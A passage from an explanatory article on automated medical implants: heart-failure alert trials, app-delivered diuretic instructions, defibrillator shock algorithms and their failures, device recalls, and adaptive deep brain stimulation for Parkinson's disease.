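An insertable cardiac monitor is much easier to implant than a pressure sensor. The ALLEVIATE-HF trial tested whether Medtronic's Reveal LINQ monitor, with experimental software, could warn of heart failure and trigger treatment. Butler, Kahwash and colleagues published the results in May 2026 as *Risk-Based Nurse-Managed Personalized Heart Failure Interventions*. All 711 patients received the monitor. For 357, an alert could start a course of extra diuretics, while the other 354 received standard care. Medtronic paid for the trial, according to *Device driven nurse led intervention safe but neutral for heart failure outcomes* (HealthDay, 2026).

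The American College of Cardiology's *ALLEVIATE-HF* describes a double-blind trial, at 52 US sites, of patients who were 71 on average. About two-thirds had hearts that pumped normally but filled poorly, unlike the patients in the combined analysis of pressure sensors.

Kahwash and colleagues describe the treatment process in a report on an earlier pilot phase. Before any alert, each patient's doctor prescribed a personal four-day plan, usually a higher dose of the diuretic the patient already took. The doctor also set limits for blood pressure and weight loss at which the patient should stop the plan. The monitor's software combined chest impedance, breathing, heart rate, atrial fibrillation and activity into a risk score. When the score crossed the threshold, an alert went to a central team of heart failure nurses employed by Medtronic.

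The nurses first checked for reasons to postpone treatment. A fever or low blood pressure delayed it by seven days, a recent change in heart failure medicines by 14 days, and a problem with the monitor by 30 days. If they found no such reason, they told the patient to start the four-day course, even if the patient felt well. They could repeat the course up to three times in 90 days if the score was still high two weeks after it ended.

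The treatment appeared safe. Patients took 931 courses, and only three (0.32%) led to a serious adverse event linked to the medicine. But it didn't improve their health. The researchers compared each patient in the treatment group with each one in the other group, first on death from heart disease, then on hospital stays and outpatient treatment for heart failure, and finally on quality of life and walking distance. The treated patient did better in 79 comparisons for every 100 in which the other patient did better. This "win ratio" of 0.79 had a 95% confidence interval from 0.62 to 1.01, so the treatment group's worse results narrowly missed statistical significance.

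The treated group had started with slightly better quality-of-life scores, which left less room for improvement. After the researchers adjusted for that, the win ratio was 1.02, or no difference. The adjustment was exploratory, and it doesn't remove the more worrying excess of heart failure events and deaths from heart disease in the treated group. Sensible Medicine's *Good Ideas Need to Pass Muster in the RCT*, a critical commentary, reports 133 of these in the treated group and 93 in the other. Butler and colleagues give a hazard ratio of 1.43, with a range from 0.95 to 2.15. Chance could explain the excess, but a reduction of more than about 5% is unlikely.

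### Was the response too cautious, or was the signal wrong?

According to the American College of Cardiology, only 31% of patients' first alerts led to treatment within 14 days, and only 64% of the patients who had an alert received the course of treatment within six months.

| Deaths from heart disease and heart failure events | Number |
|---|---|
| All events in the treatment group | 133 |
| Events that followed a high-risk alert | 80 |
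| Events that followed an alert treated within 14 days | About 14 |

If the 80 events are part of the 133, about 40% came without a high-risk alert, and only about one in ten followed an alert that had led to prompt treatment. Butler and colleagues suggest that their approach was "overly conservative". In an accompanying editorial, Tariq Ahmad and Andrew Sauer, who also led PREEMPT-HF, write that "alerts are not treatment". They want future trials to set targets for response times and record why staff decide not to act.

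OptiLink offers some support for this view. In a later analysis cited by Calvanese and colleagues, patients whom doctors had contacted appropriately after an alert had a 39% lower rate of death from heart disease or a first hospital stay. But patients were not randomly assigned to receive appropriate contact, so those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways.

The word "untreated" can also be misleading. The most common reasons for withholding the course in ALLEVIATE-HF were other medical conditions and a recent change in heart failure medicines, which meant a doctor had already adjusted the patient's treatment. A faster system would have given some of these people a second adjustment before the first had taken effect, and others a diuretic for what was really a chest infection.

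The pilot phase gives reasons to doubt the signal. Alerts began an average of 166 days before the heart failure events they preceded. A score that stays high for more than five months identifies a patient at generally high risk, but is little help in choosing which week to give a four-day treatment. Six of the 23 events in the pilot had no high-risk period in the 30 days before them. In the main trial, 60% of all patients had at least one alert.

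Patients in the pilot lost an average of only 1.5 pounds (0.7 kilograms) per course. The dose may have been too small, or many of them may not have had much extra fluid to lose. Patients had no new or worsening symptoms at the start of about half the courses. Symptoms cleared after 80% of the courses given to people who had them, but some would have recovered without the extra medicine, and the pilot had no valid comparison group to show how many.

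Undertreatment alone should have made the two groups' results similar, so it does not explain the treated group's 40 extra events. More people in that group had previously had a heart attack (24% compared with 16%), which may account for part of the difference. Regular contact with nurses may also have led doctors to find and treat more episodes. The researchers cannot rule out direct harm from the diuretic, but it seems a less likely cause, since few events followed prompt treatment and they linked only three serious adverse events to the drug.

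Both explanations for the trial's failure are probably partly right. The response was slow, but even a perfect response could not have prevented events that came without an alert. A more informative trial would randomly assign patients, when an alert occurs, to either treatment within a day or two or usual care. Engineers deciding whether to improve the score or speed up the response need to know why the trial failed. Sensible Medicine argues that the reasons do not matter, which is true for a clinic deciding whether to buy the system as tested.

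In a second paper from the trial, the monitors found dangerous fast rhythms of the lower chambers in 20% of patients, and 23% later received another heart device such as a pacemaker. Treatment in response to heart failure alerts made no difference to these rhythms. Sensible Medicine objects to using such findings to justify the monitors after they failed in their intended purpose. Finding more arrhythmias is a different goal, and the LOOP results show that it would need its own trial to show that patients benefit.

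### Sending medication instructions directly to patients

If slow responses were the main problem, one solution is to let software contact the patient. In October 2026, Abbott announced that the FDA had approved such a feature for CardioMEMS, called the Dynamic Treatment Plan. According to the company's description (Hodson, 2026), a clinician sets up a plan for changing a patient's medicines when lung-artery pressure changes, and the system can then send the instructions directly to the patient through a phone app, CardioGuide HF. Abbott planned to make the feature available before the end of the year.

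The clinician therefore decides in advance which change in pressure should trigger an instruction and what the instruction should be. For example, the instruction might be to take one extra diuretic tablet a day for three days if the pressure stays above a chosen limit. Abbott's *Meet the CardioGuide HF App for the CardioMEMS HF System* calls this "clinician-led patient self-management". Unlike a closed-loop device, the system cannot change the dose by itself, because the patient still has to take the tablet. But no clinician needs to review the day's reading before the instruction arrives, which complicates liability if the instruction is wrong.

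Abbott's announcement does not describe what the software checks each time. According to Abbott's *CardioMEMS App Instructional Visual Guide for HF system*, an earlier app relied on a clinician to enter each medication change, and patients had to confirm that they were taking their current medicines properly before seeing the change. Those who did not confirm were told to contact their clinic. The new feature could require the same confirmation, but even an honest patient could not report a problem they didn't know about, such as a fall in kidney function.

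The nurses' checks in ALLEVIATE-HF caused much of the delay but also protected patients from unsuitable treatment. Suppose a family doctor doubles a woman's diuretic on Monday. Her pressure may still be high on Tuesday, and an automatic plan with no record of the change could trigger an instruction to take even more. Too much diuretic can cause dehydration, low blood pressure and kidney damage. A safe plan would need a way to pause after such a change, a limit on repeated instructions, and a point at which a clinician takes over.

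Messages to a patient's phone can also arrive late or not at all. Abbott's *CardioMEMS Patient App Flyer*, written for the earlier app, warns that this can happen because of the phone's settings, its data service or the patient's surroundings. A patient who receives no message may assume that no change is necessary.

In CHAMPION, GUIDE-HF and MONITOR-HF, clinicians interpreted the pressure readings, so these trials do not show that automatic instructions are safe or effective. LAPTOP-HF came closer to testing such instructions, because its patients measured the pressure in the heart's left upper chamber at least once a day and a device displayed what their doctor had programmed for that reading. Stanford Medicine's *Left Atrial Pressure Monitoring to Optimize Heart Failure Therapy* compares this to the way people with diabetes adjust their insulin.

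The trial stopped early on the advice of its safety board, after enrolling 486 of a planned 730 patients, according to Healio's *LAPTOP-HF* (2016). On its original measure, which included serious complications of treatment, the reduction was only 9% and could easily have been chance. The researchers then changed the measure to heart failure hospital stays over 12 months, to match CHAMPION, and found a 43% reduction, which they described as exploratory. Patients also knew which group they were in. The trial therefore supports further testing of such plans but does not establish that they work.

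Meerkin and colleagues describe a more recent system with several safeguards. It averages the pressure in the left upper chamber of the heart over five days, which reduces the effect of one unusual reading. If the average is between 11 and 17 millimetres of mercury, the patient changes nothing. At 6 to 10 or 18 to 27, the app prompts the patient to adjust the diuretic by an amount the doctor has already chosen. At 5 or below, or 28 or above, the patient adjusts it and the system notifies the doctor. It also alerts the doctor to any single extreme reading.

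Meerkin and colleagues reported results for only 13 patients using that system. None was hospitalised for heart failure over about a year, compared with an average of 0.69 stays each in a similar period beforehand. Because the study was so small and had no comparison group, it mainly shows that people can follow the instructions. Larger studies are under way. Mount Sinai's *PROACTIVE-HF-2 Trial Heart Failure NYHA Class II and III* describes a randomised test of self-management with the Cordella sensor, as part of a larger trial.

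### Do the warnings save money?

Several of the ten economic evaluations that Daghash and Sagoo reviewed in November 2026 found that software-based monitoring of heart implants was good value, or even that it cost less than usual care and produced better results. But the estimated gains in length and quality of life were generally modest, and the evaluations differed too much in their patients, algorithms and methods to compare directly.

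Few of the studies reported how many alerts clinics received or how accurate they were. The number and accuracy of alerts determine how much staff time the system uses and how many people receive unnecessary treatment. Calvanese and colleagues cite another review that found HeartLogic and TriageHF cost-effective compared with the same implants without them, though it often relied on low-quality evidence. A health system using the approach tested in ALLEVIATE-HF would have paid for the monitors, the nurses and 931 courses of treatment without preventing hospital stays.

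## What happens when a defibrillator decides by itself to give a shock?

An implantable defibrillator acts without anyone's help, whereas Abbott's heart failure app relies on the patient to take an extra tablet. The defibrillator has to act alone because ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic quivering of the heart's lower chambers, stops the circulation and makes a person collapse within seconds. Doctors have used these devices for decades, so they provide the longest record of an implant making life-or-death decisions without a clinician.

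The device must also recognise ventricular tachycardia, a fast but organised rhythm of the lower chambers that may be fatal or stop on its own. It should ignore fast rhythms that start in the upper chambers, such as atrial fibrillation, which are rarely an immediate danger.

### From heartbeat to shock

The device measures the time between beats of the heart's lower chambers. At 200 beats a minute, this interval is 300 milliseconds.

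The software then compares each interval with cut-offs the clinic has set. One short interval may only be an extra beat, so the device counts how many recent intervals are short. A common setting requires 18 of the last 24 to be short, and a slower one requires 30 of the last 40. At 200 beats a minute, reaching those counts takes at least 5.4 and 9 seconds respectively.

The count allows for some long intervals because the signal in fibrillation varies in strength and the device misses some of it. Thøgersen, Larsen and colleagues (2017), in *Failure to Treat Life-Threatening Ventricular Tachyarrhythmias in Contemporary Implantable Cardioverter–Defibrillators*, report that Boston Scientific devices allow 40% of the intervals to be long, Biotronik devices 33% and Medtronic devices 25%. In Medtronic's zone for slower arrhythmias, a single long interval resets the count to zero.

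If the rhythm is fast but not extremely fast, the device can apply further tests, called discriminators. One checks whether the rhythm began suddenly, as ventricular tachycardia usually does, or gradually, as in exercise. Another checks whether the intervals between beats are regular, because in atrial fibrillation they are irregular. A third compares the shape of each beat's signal with a stored normal beat. *When ICDs Do Not Deliver*, a review by Monkhouse and colleagues, cites two studies in which Medtronic's shape test recognised 98.6% and 90% of true ventricular rhythms. The review warns that such studies rely mostly on recordings from patients who survived.

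For many rhythms, the device first delivers a burst of rapid pacing, which can stop a tachycardia without a shock. If pacing fails, or if the rhythm looks like fibrillation, the device charges a capacitor from its battery. This took about eight seconds in one recording that Thøgersen and colleagues published. The device then checks the rhythm again and cancels the shock if the heart seems to have recovered. After a shock, it repeats the process if necessary.

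### The same rhythm under early and late settings

The most important trial of these settings, MADIT-RIT, randomly assigned 1,500 patients who had never had a dangerous ventricular rhythm to three programmes. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) lists the waiting times before treatment.

| Heart rate (beats a minute) | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
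|---|---|---|---|
| 170–199 | 2.5 seconds | Record only | 60 seconds |
| 200–249 | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 250 or more | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

Suppose a man climbs the stairs during an episode of atrial fibrillation, and his heart's lower chambers beat 190 times a minute. Under the conventional programme, his device is ready to treat him after 2.5 seconds, or about eight beats. A test for regular rhythm might prevent the treatment, but eight beats are a small sample, and irregularity is harder to detect when the intervals between beats are this short. If the test misses the irregularity, the device paces his lower chambers, which usually has no effect on a rhythm that comes from the upper ones. It may then shock him while he is fully awake.

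Under the high-rate programme, the device only records the episode unless his heart rate reaches 200 beats a minute. Under the delayed programme, it waits a minute, or about 190 beats, before treating him. If he sits down and his heart rate falls below 170 in that time, he receives no treatment.

Setting a defibrillator to treat only fast rhythms that persist makes a wrong treatment less likely but does not rule it out. *A Case of VF Misclassification Corrected by VF Therapy Assurance* describes a 58-year-old woman whose device was set to treat only rhythms of at least 222 beats a minute that lasted 30 beats. It still misclassified atrial fibrillation as ventricular fibrillation and began charging. The pacing it delivered while charging happened to end the episode.

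If the man has true ventricular fibrillation at 280 beats a minute, the conventional programme starts treatment after one second and both later programmes after 2.5 seconds. Charging takes another eight seconds, so the shock comes after roughly 9 or 10.5 seconds, a small difference.

A ventricular tachycardia of 185 beats a minute is a harder case. The conventional programme starts pacing almost at once, the delayed one waits a minute, and the high-rate one gives no treatment. Many such episodes end by themselves, but others make the patient faint or turn into fibrillation, so late treatment is mainly a risk for people with these slower tachycardias.

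### Fewer treatments and fewer deaths in MADIT-RIT

The late programmes greatly reduced inappropriate treatment, meaning pacing or shocks for a rhythm that did not come from the lower chambers.

| | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 514 | 500 | 486 |
| Any inappropriate treatment | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| Inappropriate pacing | 17% | 2% | 3% |
| Inappropriate shock | 4% | 2% | 3% |
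| Any appropriate treatment | 22% | 9% | 6% |
| Died | 6.6% | 3.2% | 4.3% |

Treatment of true ventricular rhythms also fell by more than half, but patients did not faint more often. Many of the tachycardias treated under the conventional programme would therefore have stopped on their own.

The fall in deaths is harder to explain. If unnecessary shocks had caused the extra deaths, the high-rate and delayed groups should have had clearly fewer such shocks, but the differences in inappropriate shocks could be due to chance. Most of the avoided treatments were bursts of pacing, and the American College of Cardiology suggests that pacing may itself do harm. It describes the findings as "hypothesis generating". In a later analysis, *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT*, trial investigators Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues also start from the premise that nobody has fully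 explained the reduction.

There were also few deaths, about 34 in the conventional group and 16 in the high-rate group. The hazard ratio for death was 0.45 with the high-rate programme (plausible range 0.24 to 0.85) and 0.56 with the delayed programme (0.30 to 1.02, which just includes 1, or no effect). Late treatment was at least as safe as early treatment in this trial, but it may not halve deaths elsewhere.

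Some later accounts overstate the effect on shocks. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* reports a hazard ratio of 0.21 for inappropriate shocks, but that figure also covers pacing. The same paper describes ADVANCE III, a randomised trial in which the 30-of-40 count led to fewer inappropriate shocks than the 18-of-24 count, with no increase in fainting. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?* reports that in PREPARE, an earlier non-randomised study, 9% of patients with late settings had a shock in the first year, compared with 17% of patients from previous trials.

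The Heart Rhythm Society's *2015 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/SOLAECE Expert Consensus Statement*, issued jointly with three other heart-rhythm societies, turned this evidence into general advice. For patients who have never had a dangerous ventricular rhythm, it recommends programming the defibrillator to treat no rhythm slower than a cut-off between 185 and 200 beats a minute.

Many clinics have not followed it. In *Contemporary adherence to therapy restrictive implantable cardioverter-defibrillator programming*, Saleh, Arnold and colleagues examined 1,815 European devices implanted in such patients between 2018 and 2022. They found that 68.7% did not meet the standard for late treatment, and about a third could treat rhythms of 180 beats a minute or slower.

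### How often shocks are inappropriate

*Long-Term Complications Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* cites a 1996 study in which 18% of 1,544 patients had at least one inappropriate shock within five years. In MADIT II, another early trial, 13% had one within two years. With modern settings, about 7% of patients have one within four years, according to *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy*.

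A large hospital's records suggest an even lower rate of inappropriate shocks. *Incidence and risk factors for first and recurrent ICD shock therapy* followed patients for a median of more than four years. One in eight had an appropriate shock, and inappropriate shocks were about a fifth as common, which would mean roughly one patient in 40 had one.

Newer designs can give inappropriate shocks more often. Some defibrillators keep their lead outside the heart and blood vessels, which avoids certain complications but gives a less selective signal. In *Real-World Experience With the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through 1 Year*, 7.1% of patients with one such device had an inappropriate shock in the first year. The figure was 9.8% in an earlier study, before Medtronic added software to stop the device counting signals from the heart's upper chambers as heartbeats. The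 researchers think better implant technique and choice of patients may also have lowered the rate.

An inappropriate shock usually comes without warning to someone who feels well. *New Diseases Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices (CIEDs)* describes shocks as highly distressing and often traumatic, with a lasting effect on quality of life. *Half of implantable cardioverter-defibrillator patients remain at risk of painful shocks* (2024), a review of 18 years of hospital records, found that about half of defibrillator patients remain at risk of painful shocks in their last moments. Clinics can prevent this by switching off the shock function in time.

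It is less clear whether inappropriate shocks shorten lives. Patients who had them in MADIT II were twice as likely to die. But *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction* reports that atrial fibrillation and other fast rhythms from the upper chambers caused more than 80% of those shocks, and such rhythms often accompany worse heart disease. *New Diseases Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices (CIEDs)* also cites a study in which repeated shocks for atrial fibrillation were linked to a worse outlook, while shocks caused by a faulty lead were not. This suggests that the underlying illness explains much of the link between inappropriate shocks and death.

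### Broken leads and stray electricity

A defibrillator can be set to wait for a faster or longer-lasting heart rhythm before it treats. This helps less against electrical noise from a broken lead, because the device can read the noise as a heart rate above any cut-off, and the noise can continue for a long time.

*A Case of 25 Inappropriate Automatic Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Shocks* (Morrison, Voleti and Cannizzaro, 2023) describes a patient whose device delivered 25 shocks and 22 bursts of pacing, probably because two leads had fractured. One burst of pacing came at a vulnerable point in the heartbeat and started a real ventricular tachycardia. Emergency staff stopped the treatment by placing two magnets on the patient's chest. A magnet temporarily suspends shocks in most defibrillators, though the response depends on the model and its settings.

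Oversensing can also happen with intact leads. *Multiple inappropriate implantable cardiac defibrillator therapies in rapid succession* (Marbach, Yeo and colleagues, 2017) describes a 74-year-old man who felt a jolt while plugging in his phone and assumed that the socket had shocked him. His defibrillator had misread electrical interference as an arrhythmia and treated him for it. The interference came first from a nerve-stimulation machine and later from the faulty socket.

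Software can detect some lead failures early. After many of Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis leads failed, the company developed an alert that recognises typical lead noise and makes the device wait longer before treating. NEJM's blog reported that 38% of 213 patients with the alert had more than one inappropriate shock, compared with 70% of 213 without it. A year after the software's release, 30% of remotely monitored patients still did not have it. Clinics had to install it during an office visit (*Downloadable Software Could Cut Risk of ICD Shocks*, Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology, 2010).

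### When the shock doesn't come

Thøgersen and colleagues collected ten cases in which a working defibrillator did not treat a life-threatening rhythm in time. Five patients died, four needed a shock from an external defibrillator, and a delayed shock from the implant saved the other.

One of those who died was a 66-year-old man whose heart went from a tachycardia of about 153 beats a minute into fibrillation. His device detected the fibrillation and charged. But small signals followed large ones so quickly that it missed several and measured the intervals between signals as longer than they were. After five of these long intervals, it registered the fibrillation as over and cancelled the shock. Paramedics restarted his heart 13 minutes after he collapsed, but he died of brain damage.

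The fifth interval was 332 milliseconds. His device counted it as normal because its cut-off was 190 beats a minute (315 milliseconds). A trial of the same maker's devices used a cut-off of 180 beats a minute (333 milliseconds). At that setting, the device would not have counted the interval as normal, and the man would have received the shock.

Another patient, a 75-year-old man, also died after his device withheld treatment because of tests meant to prevent unnecessary shocks in people with atrial fibrillation. His ventricular tachycardia failed the test for sudden onset because it began with a change of 19% and the device required 20%. Thirteen minutes later he was in ventricular fibrillation. Because the device missed some signals, it measured a rate of only 217 beats a minute, slow enough for the regularity test to apply. Fibrillation is irregular, so the device classified it as a harmless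 rhythm from the upper chambers.

The lead alert can cause a similar problem. A 41-year-old man went into fibrillation the night after his implant, and his device counted some beats twice. The alert wrongly classified the double counting as lead noise and, during the emergency, raised the requirement for detecting fibrillation from 18 of 24 short intervals to 30 of 40. The device had already failed to detect the fibrillation before this change, but the higher requirement made later detection harder. Hospital staff saved him with external shocks.

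At least four of the ten patients would have received a prompt shock if their devices had used a cut-off tested in a trial of the same maker's devices. Each trial used one maker's devices, but the 2015 advice applied the results to other makers' devices, which sense and count heartbeats differently. In those trials, none of the 6,414 patients whose devices were set to delay treatment died of an untreated arrhythmia. The true risk could still be as high as about one in 2,100, and that limit applies only to the settings tested.

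Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues (2020), in *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement*, revised the advice for each maker's devices to reduce failures to treat lethal rhythms. They defended the 2015 statement's general approach, arguing that trials and large registries should count for more than individual cases. They pointed out that patients never know when they have avoided an unnecessary shock, whereas a device that fails to treat a lethal rhythm records the event in detail.

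Monkhouse and colleagues object that hardly anyone reads those records. Their London hospital found no missed arrhythmias among 849 patients over about 20 months. It later learned that six patients in its clinic of more than 4,000 had died without the shocks they needed, because staff happened to download data from their devices after death. Staff had checked the devices of only 21 patients who died, so nobody knows how many other cases there were. The six are 29% of those checked, but that rate can't be generalized to all defibrillator patients, since staff tend to check the devices of people who died unexpectedly.

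Routine checks after death would give a better estimate. Monkhouse and colleagues want clinics to do them within 24 to 48 hours, before new recordings overwrite the important ones. Several of the researchers have received money from device makers.

Abbott has added a second check to some of its defibrillators. The check uses a signal from a wider area of the heart to confirm an arrhythmia when the usual signal is too weak (Okubo, Matsuzaki and colleagues, 2024, *Utility of using far‐field R‐wave signals*).

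### Faults in the device itself

A defibrillator can also identify the rhythm correctly but deliver too little energy. In 2023, Medtronic recalled 348,616 defibrillators for this reason, after 28 complaints and 22 injuries but no reported deaths, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *About 350K Medtronic defibrillators recalled*. Hauser, Kapphahn-Bergs and colleagues (2024), in *Failure to defibrillate or cardiovert due to premature truncation of biphasic shocks*, report that this fault cut shocks to between 0 and 12 joules. A separate fault, which led to a recall in 2022, still allowed shocks of about 32 joules. Medtronic told doctors not to replace working devices as a precaution, because changing the direction of the current might avoid the more serious fault.

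The risk from such a fault can look very small if the calculation includes patients who never need a shock. Medtronic's *Potential for Intermittent-Reduced-Energy Shock Due To Short Circuit Protection Event* (2024) projected that, without a software update, the 2022 fault would affect 0.18% of about 80,000 devices within two years. Among patients who needed high-energy treatment, the projected rate was about 5%.

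*Clinical significance of field safety notices concerning implantable pacemakers and defibrillators* (Ren, Baruffini and colleagues, 2026) covers 956 safety notices published in 20 countries from 2014 to 2024. Removing duplicates left 121 notices describing 124 problems. Electrical or electronic faults made up 26%, and manufacturing or packaging faults 11%. The most common specific fault, at 9%, was a battery that ran down too early.

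Another 40% initially had no fault category because they were updates to earlier notices. The researchers examined these and found 52 underlying problems, of which 31% were electrical and 31% involved software. The software problems included programs that froze or ran late. A few notices concerned unauthorised access to a computer system.

These are shares of notices, not of failures or injured patients. One notice may cover a few devices or several hundred thousand. Notices may also omit failures like those Thøgersen and colleagues described, in which every part worked as designed but the settings did not suit the patient's arrhythmia.

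### When a backup mode causes harm

Pacemakers and defibrillators have a simple backup programme for serious internal errors. It keeps basic treatment going but replaces the settings the clinic chose for the patient.

Some of Boston Scientific's Accolade pacemakers switch to a backup called Safety Mode when battery problems force three restarts within 48 hours. Cardiovascular Business' *FDA announces Class I recall of Boston Scientific pacemakers* reports that the change is irreversible, so the patient needs a new pacemaker. The FDA (2024) warned that Safety Mode's limited functions had failed to regulate some patients' hearts properly. By March 18, 2026, Boston Scientific had reported four deaths and 2,557 serious injuries associated with the problem, according to the FDA's *Pacemaker Correction* (2026). The injury count probably includes many early replacement operations. When the battery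 is low, even the signal from a clinic's programming device can trigger Safety Mode in some patients who depend on pacing.

A defibrillator's backup mode can cause unnecessary shocks. Qian, Channels and colleagues (2022) describe a 56-year-old woman whose Abbott defibrillator had repeatedly connected to and disconnected from her home transmitter (*Radiofrequency remote monitor software patch update without cybersecurity implantable cardioverter-defibrillator firmware update*). The defibrillator's old internal software treated this as a possible cyberattack and switched to backup mode. Her clinic had set treatment to begin at 160 beats a minute, with a faster zone starting at 214. The backup mode had a single zone starting at 146 and needed only 12 beats, or about five seconds.

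She was sitting on her couch when she felt the first shock. A second came two hours later. The cause was probably atrial fibrillation, since she had a fast 14-hour episode the month before. Her doctors could not confirm this because the backup mode stored no heart recordings. They restored her settings and updated the software. The new version responds to a suspected attack by switching off the radio link until a clinic checks the device.

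This kind of reset had affected about one in 330 of some 83,000 similar defibrillators on Abbott's network, all without the update. The update carried a much smaller risk. It left eight of 196,800 defibrillators (about one in 25,000) permanently stuck in backup mode, and these had to be replaced.

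## How do brain, spinal and glucose implants adjust treatment, and how can they go wrong?

Defibrillators deliver a large shock in a rare emergency, but other closed-loop implants make small adjustments all day. One wrong adjustment usually does little harm, but a badly tuned device can give a patient too much or too little treatment for weeks. A recent example of this continual adjustment is adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, which the FDA approved on February 20, 2025, as a feature of Medtronic's Percept stimulators.

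Most people with Parkinson's take levodopa, which the brain converts into the dopamine it lacks. As the disease advances, each dose wears off sooner. Patients then alternate between "on" time, when treatment controls their symptoms, and "off" time, when they become slow, stiff or shaky. Too much treatment can cause dyskinesia (involuntary movements). Conventional stimulation stays constant, so it may be too weak just before a dose and too strong after one.

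According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025), Medtronic had already built the adaptive feature into its Percept implants but left it disabled, so clinics can use software to turn it on in people who had their surgery years earlier. Patients in Japan have been able to use it since 2020.

### The brain signal behind the adjustments

The electrodes that deliver the pulses can also record the combined activity of many nearby nerve cells. When those cells fire in rhythm, the recording shows a wave. In Parkinson's disease, waves in the beta band (13 to 30 cycles a second) tend to be unusually strong in the areas where surgeons place the electrodes. These waves grow stronger as levodopa wears off and weaken when the patient takes another dose or receives more stimulation. Their strength can therefore roughly indicate how much stimulation the patient needs.

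Beta activity is an imperfect guide to symptoms. In their review *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues (2026) report that it explains only about 17% to 20% of the difference in symptom severity between patients. It is linked most closely to slowness and less closely to stiffness, and it does not track tremor. Changes within one patient, which the stimulator relies on, may be more informative than comparisons between patients.

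Medtronic's system searches a slightly wider range, 8 to 30 cycles a second. The clinician chooses a peak in the patient's recording, and the device measures the strength of a narrow band around it. Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues (2024), in *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy*, found a usable signal in 84% of 68 patients. Some doctors had checked for the signal before enrolling a patient, which may have raised that figure. But most patients had older leads that Medtronic had not designed for recording, and newer leads may do better.

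### A fast controller and a slow one

The single-threshold controller reacts to brief bursts of beta activity. Researchers have linked bursts longer than about half a second to worse symptoms. The device updates its measurement every tenth of a second. If beta stays above the threshold for a set time of 0.2 to 0.5 seconds, stimulation rises to its upper limit within a quarter of a second. When beta falls below the threshold, stimulation drops to its lower limit just as quickly. In a patient with usable signals on both sides of the brain, a burst on one side raises stimulation on both.

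The dual-threshold controller follows slower changes, such as a dose of levodopa taking effect. Stimulation gradually rises while beta is above an upper threshold or falls while beta is below a lower one, and stays the same in between. By default, stimulation takes 2.5 minutes to rise through its full range and 5 minutes to fall.

In both modes, a clinician sets the range of current. The upper limit is the highest safe current that controls the patient's symptoms without troublesome side effects when levodopa has worn off. The lower limit is the weakest current that still controls symptoms when the drug is working. In some earlier studies, stimulation could fall to zero, and in at least one of them symptoms sometimes returned.

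The trial's clinicians then used these current limits to find the beta thresholds. For the dual-threshold mode, they set stimulation to its lower limit and used the average strength of beta over 30 seconds as the upper threshold. They repeated the measurement at the upper limit to get the lower threshold.

### One wrong reading, step by step

This simplified version of the dual-threshold rule uses invented numbers. Beta is in arbitrary units, and stimulation is in milliamps (mA).

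```
once a minute:
    measure beta
    if beta is above 200:
        raise stimulation by 0.4 mA, but not above 3.0
    else if beta is below 100:
        lower stimulation by 0.2 mA, but not below 2.0
    else:
        leave stimulation unchanged
```

Suppose a woman's stimulation starts at 2.4 mA, shortly before her next dose of levodopa takes effect.

| Minute | Beta reading | What is happening | Stimulation afterwards |
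|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | Symptoms under control | 2.4 mA |
| 2 | 230 | Last dose wearing off | 2.8 mA |
| 3 | 240 | Last dose wearing off | 3.0 mA (upper limit) |
| 4 | 160 | New dose starting to work | 3.0 mA |
| 5 | 80 | New dose working | 2.8 mA |
| 6 | 70 | New dose working | 2.6 mA |
| 7 | 260 | She walks across the room, and movement distorts the recording | 3.0 mA |
| 8 | 75 | She sits down | 2.8 mA |
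| 9 | 75 | Still sitting | 2.6 mA |

Her true beta level in minute 7 was still about 75, so stimulation should have fallen to 2.4 mA. The false reading raised it to 3.0 mA instead, just as the drug was working well. If her readings stay low, stimulation will reach 2.0 mA in minute 12 rather than minute 9. The upper limit prevented a larger error, which is why it has to be safe even when the patient doesn't need so much current.

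The real device measures far more often than once a minute. It filters out short disturbances by averaging its readings and ignoring very brief changes, but a long walk can last too long for it to filter out.

### ADAPT-PD: from 68 patients to 45

The approval was based on ADAPT-PD, a trial that Medtronic sponsored at ten centres in the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and France. Its main group was 68 people already doing well on constant stimulation. The researchers separately analysed another 17 people, whose electrodes steer current in one direction.

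| Stage | Patients remaining | Why patients had left |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | 68 | |
| Finished a baseline period on constant stimulation | 53 | Ten had no usable brain signal |
| Continued to set-up of adaptive stimulation | 52 | One withdrew |
| Tested in at least one adaptive mode | 45 | Three had practical problems, and for the others set-up failed or the treatment suited them badly |
| Chose adaptive stimulation for long-term use | 44 | One returned to constant stimulation |
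| Finished about ten more months | 40 | Reasons included travel and a preference for constant stimulation |

About a third of the patients therefore left before the main test. Clinicians spent up to two months adjusting each mode, which went forward only if the patient and clinician judged it acceptable compared with constant stimulation. Doctors managed to set up the single-threshold mode for 43 patients, 8 of whom found it unacceptable, and the dual-threshold mode for 46, 6 of whom found it unacceptable. The main test had 35 patients use the single-threshold mode for a month and 40 use the dual-threshold mode. Thirty of them tried both, in random order.

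The results describe people who had already tried adaptive stimulation and found it tolerable, so they overstate how well it would work for everyone who tries it. Selecting participants this way still makes sense for a product that clinics can switch off if it doesn't help.

### A two-hour loss could count as success

Patients recorded in diaries every half hour whether they were "on," "off" or asleep, and whether dyskinesia was troublesome. The main measure was "good on-time," the hours each day when treatment controlled symptoms without troublesome dyskinesia.

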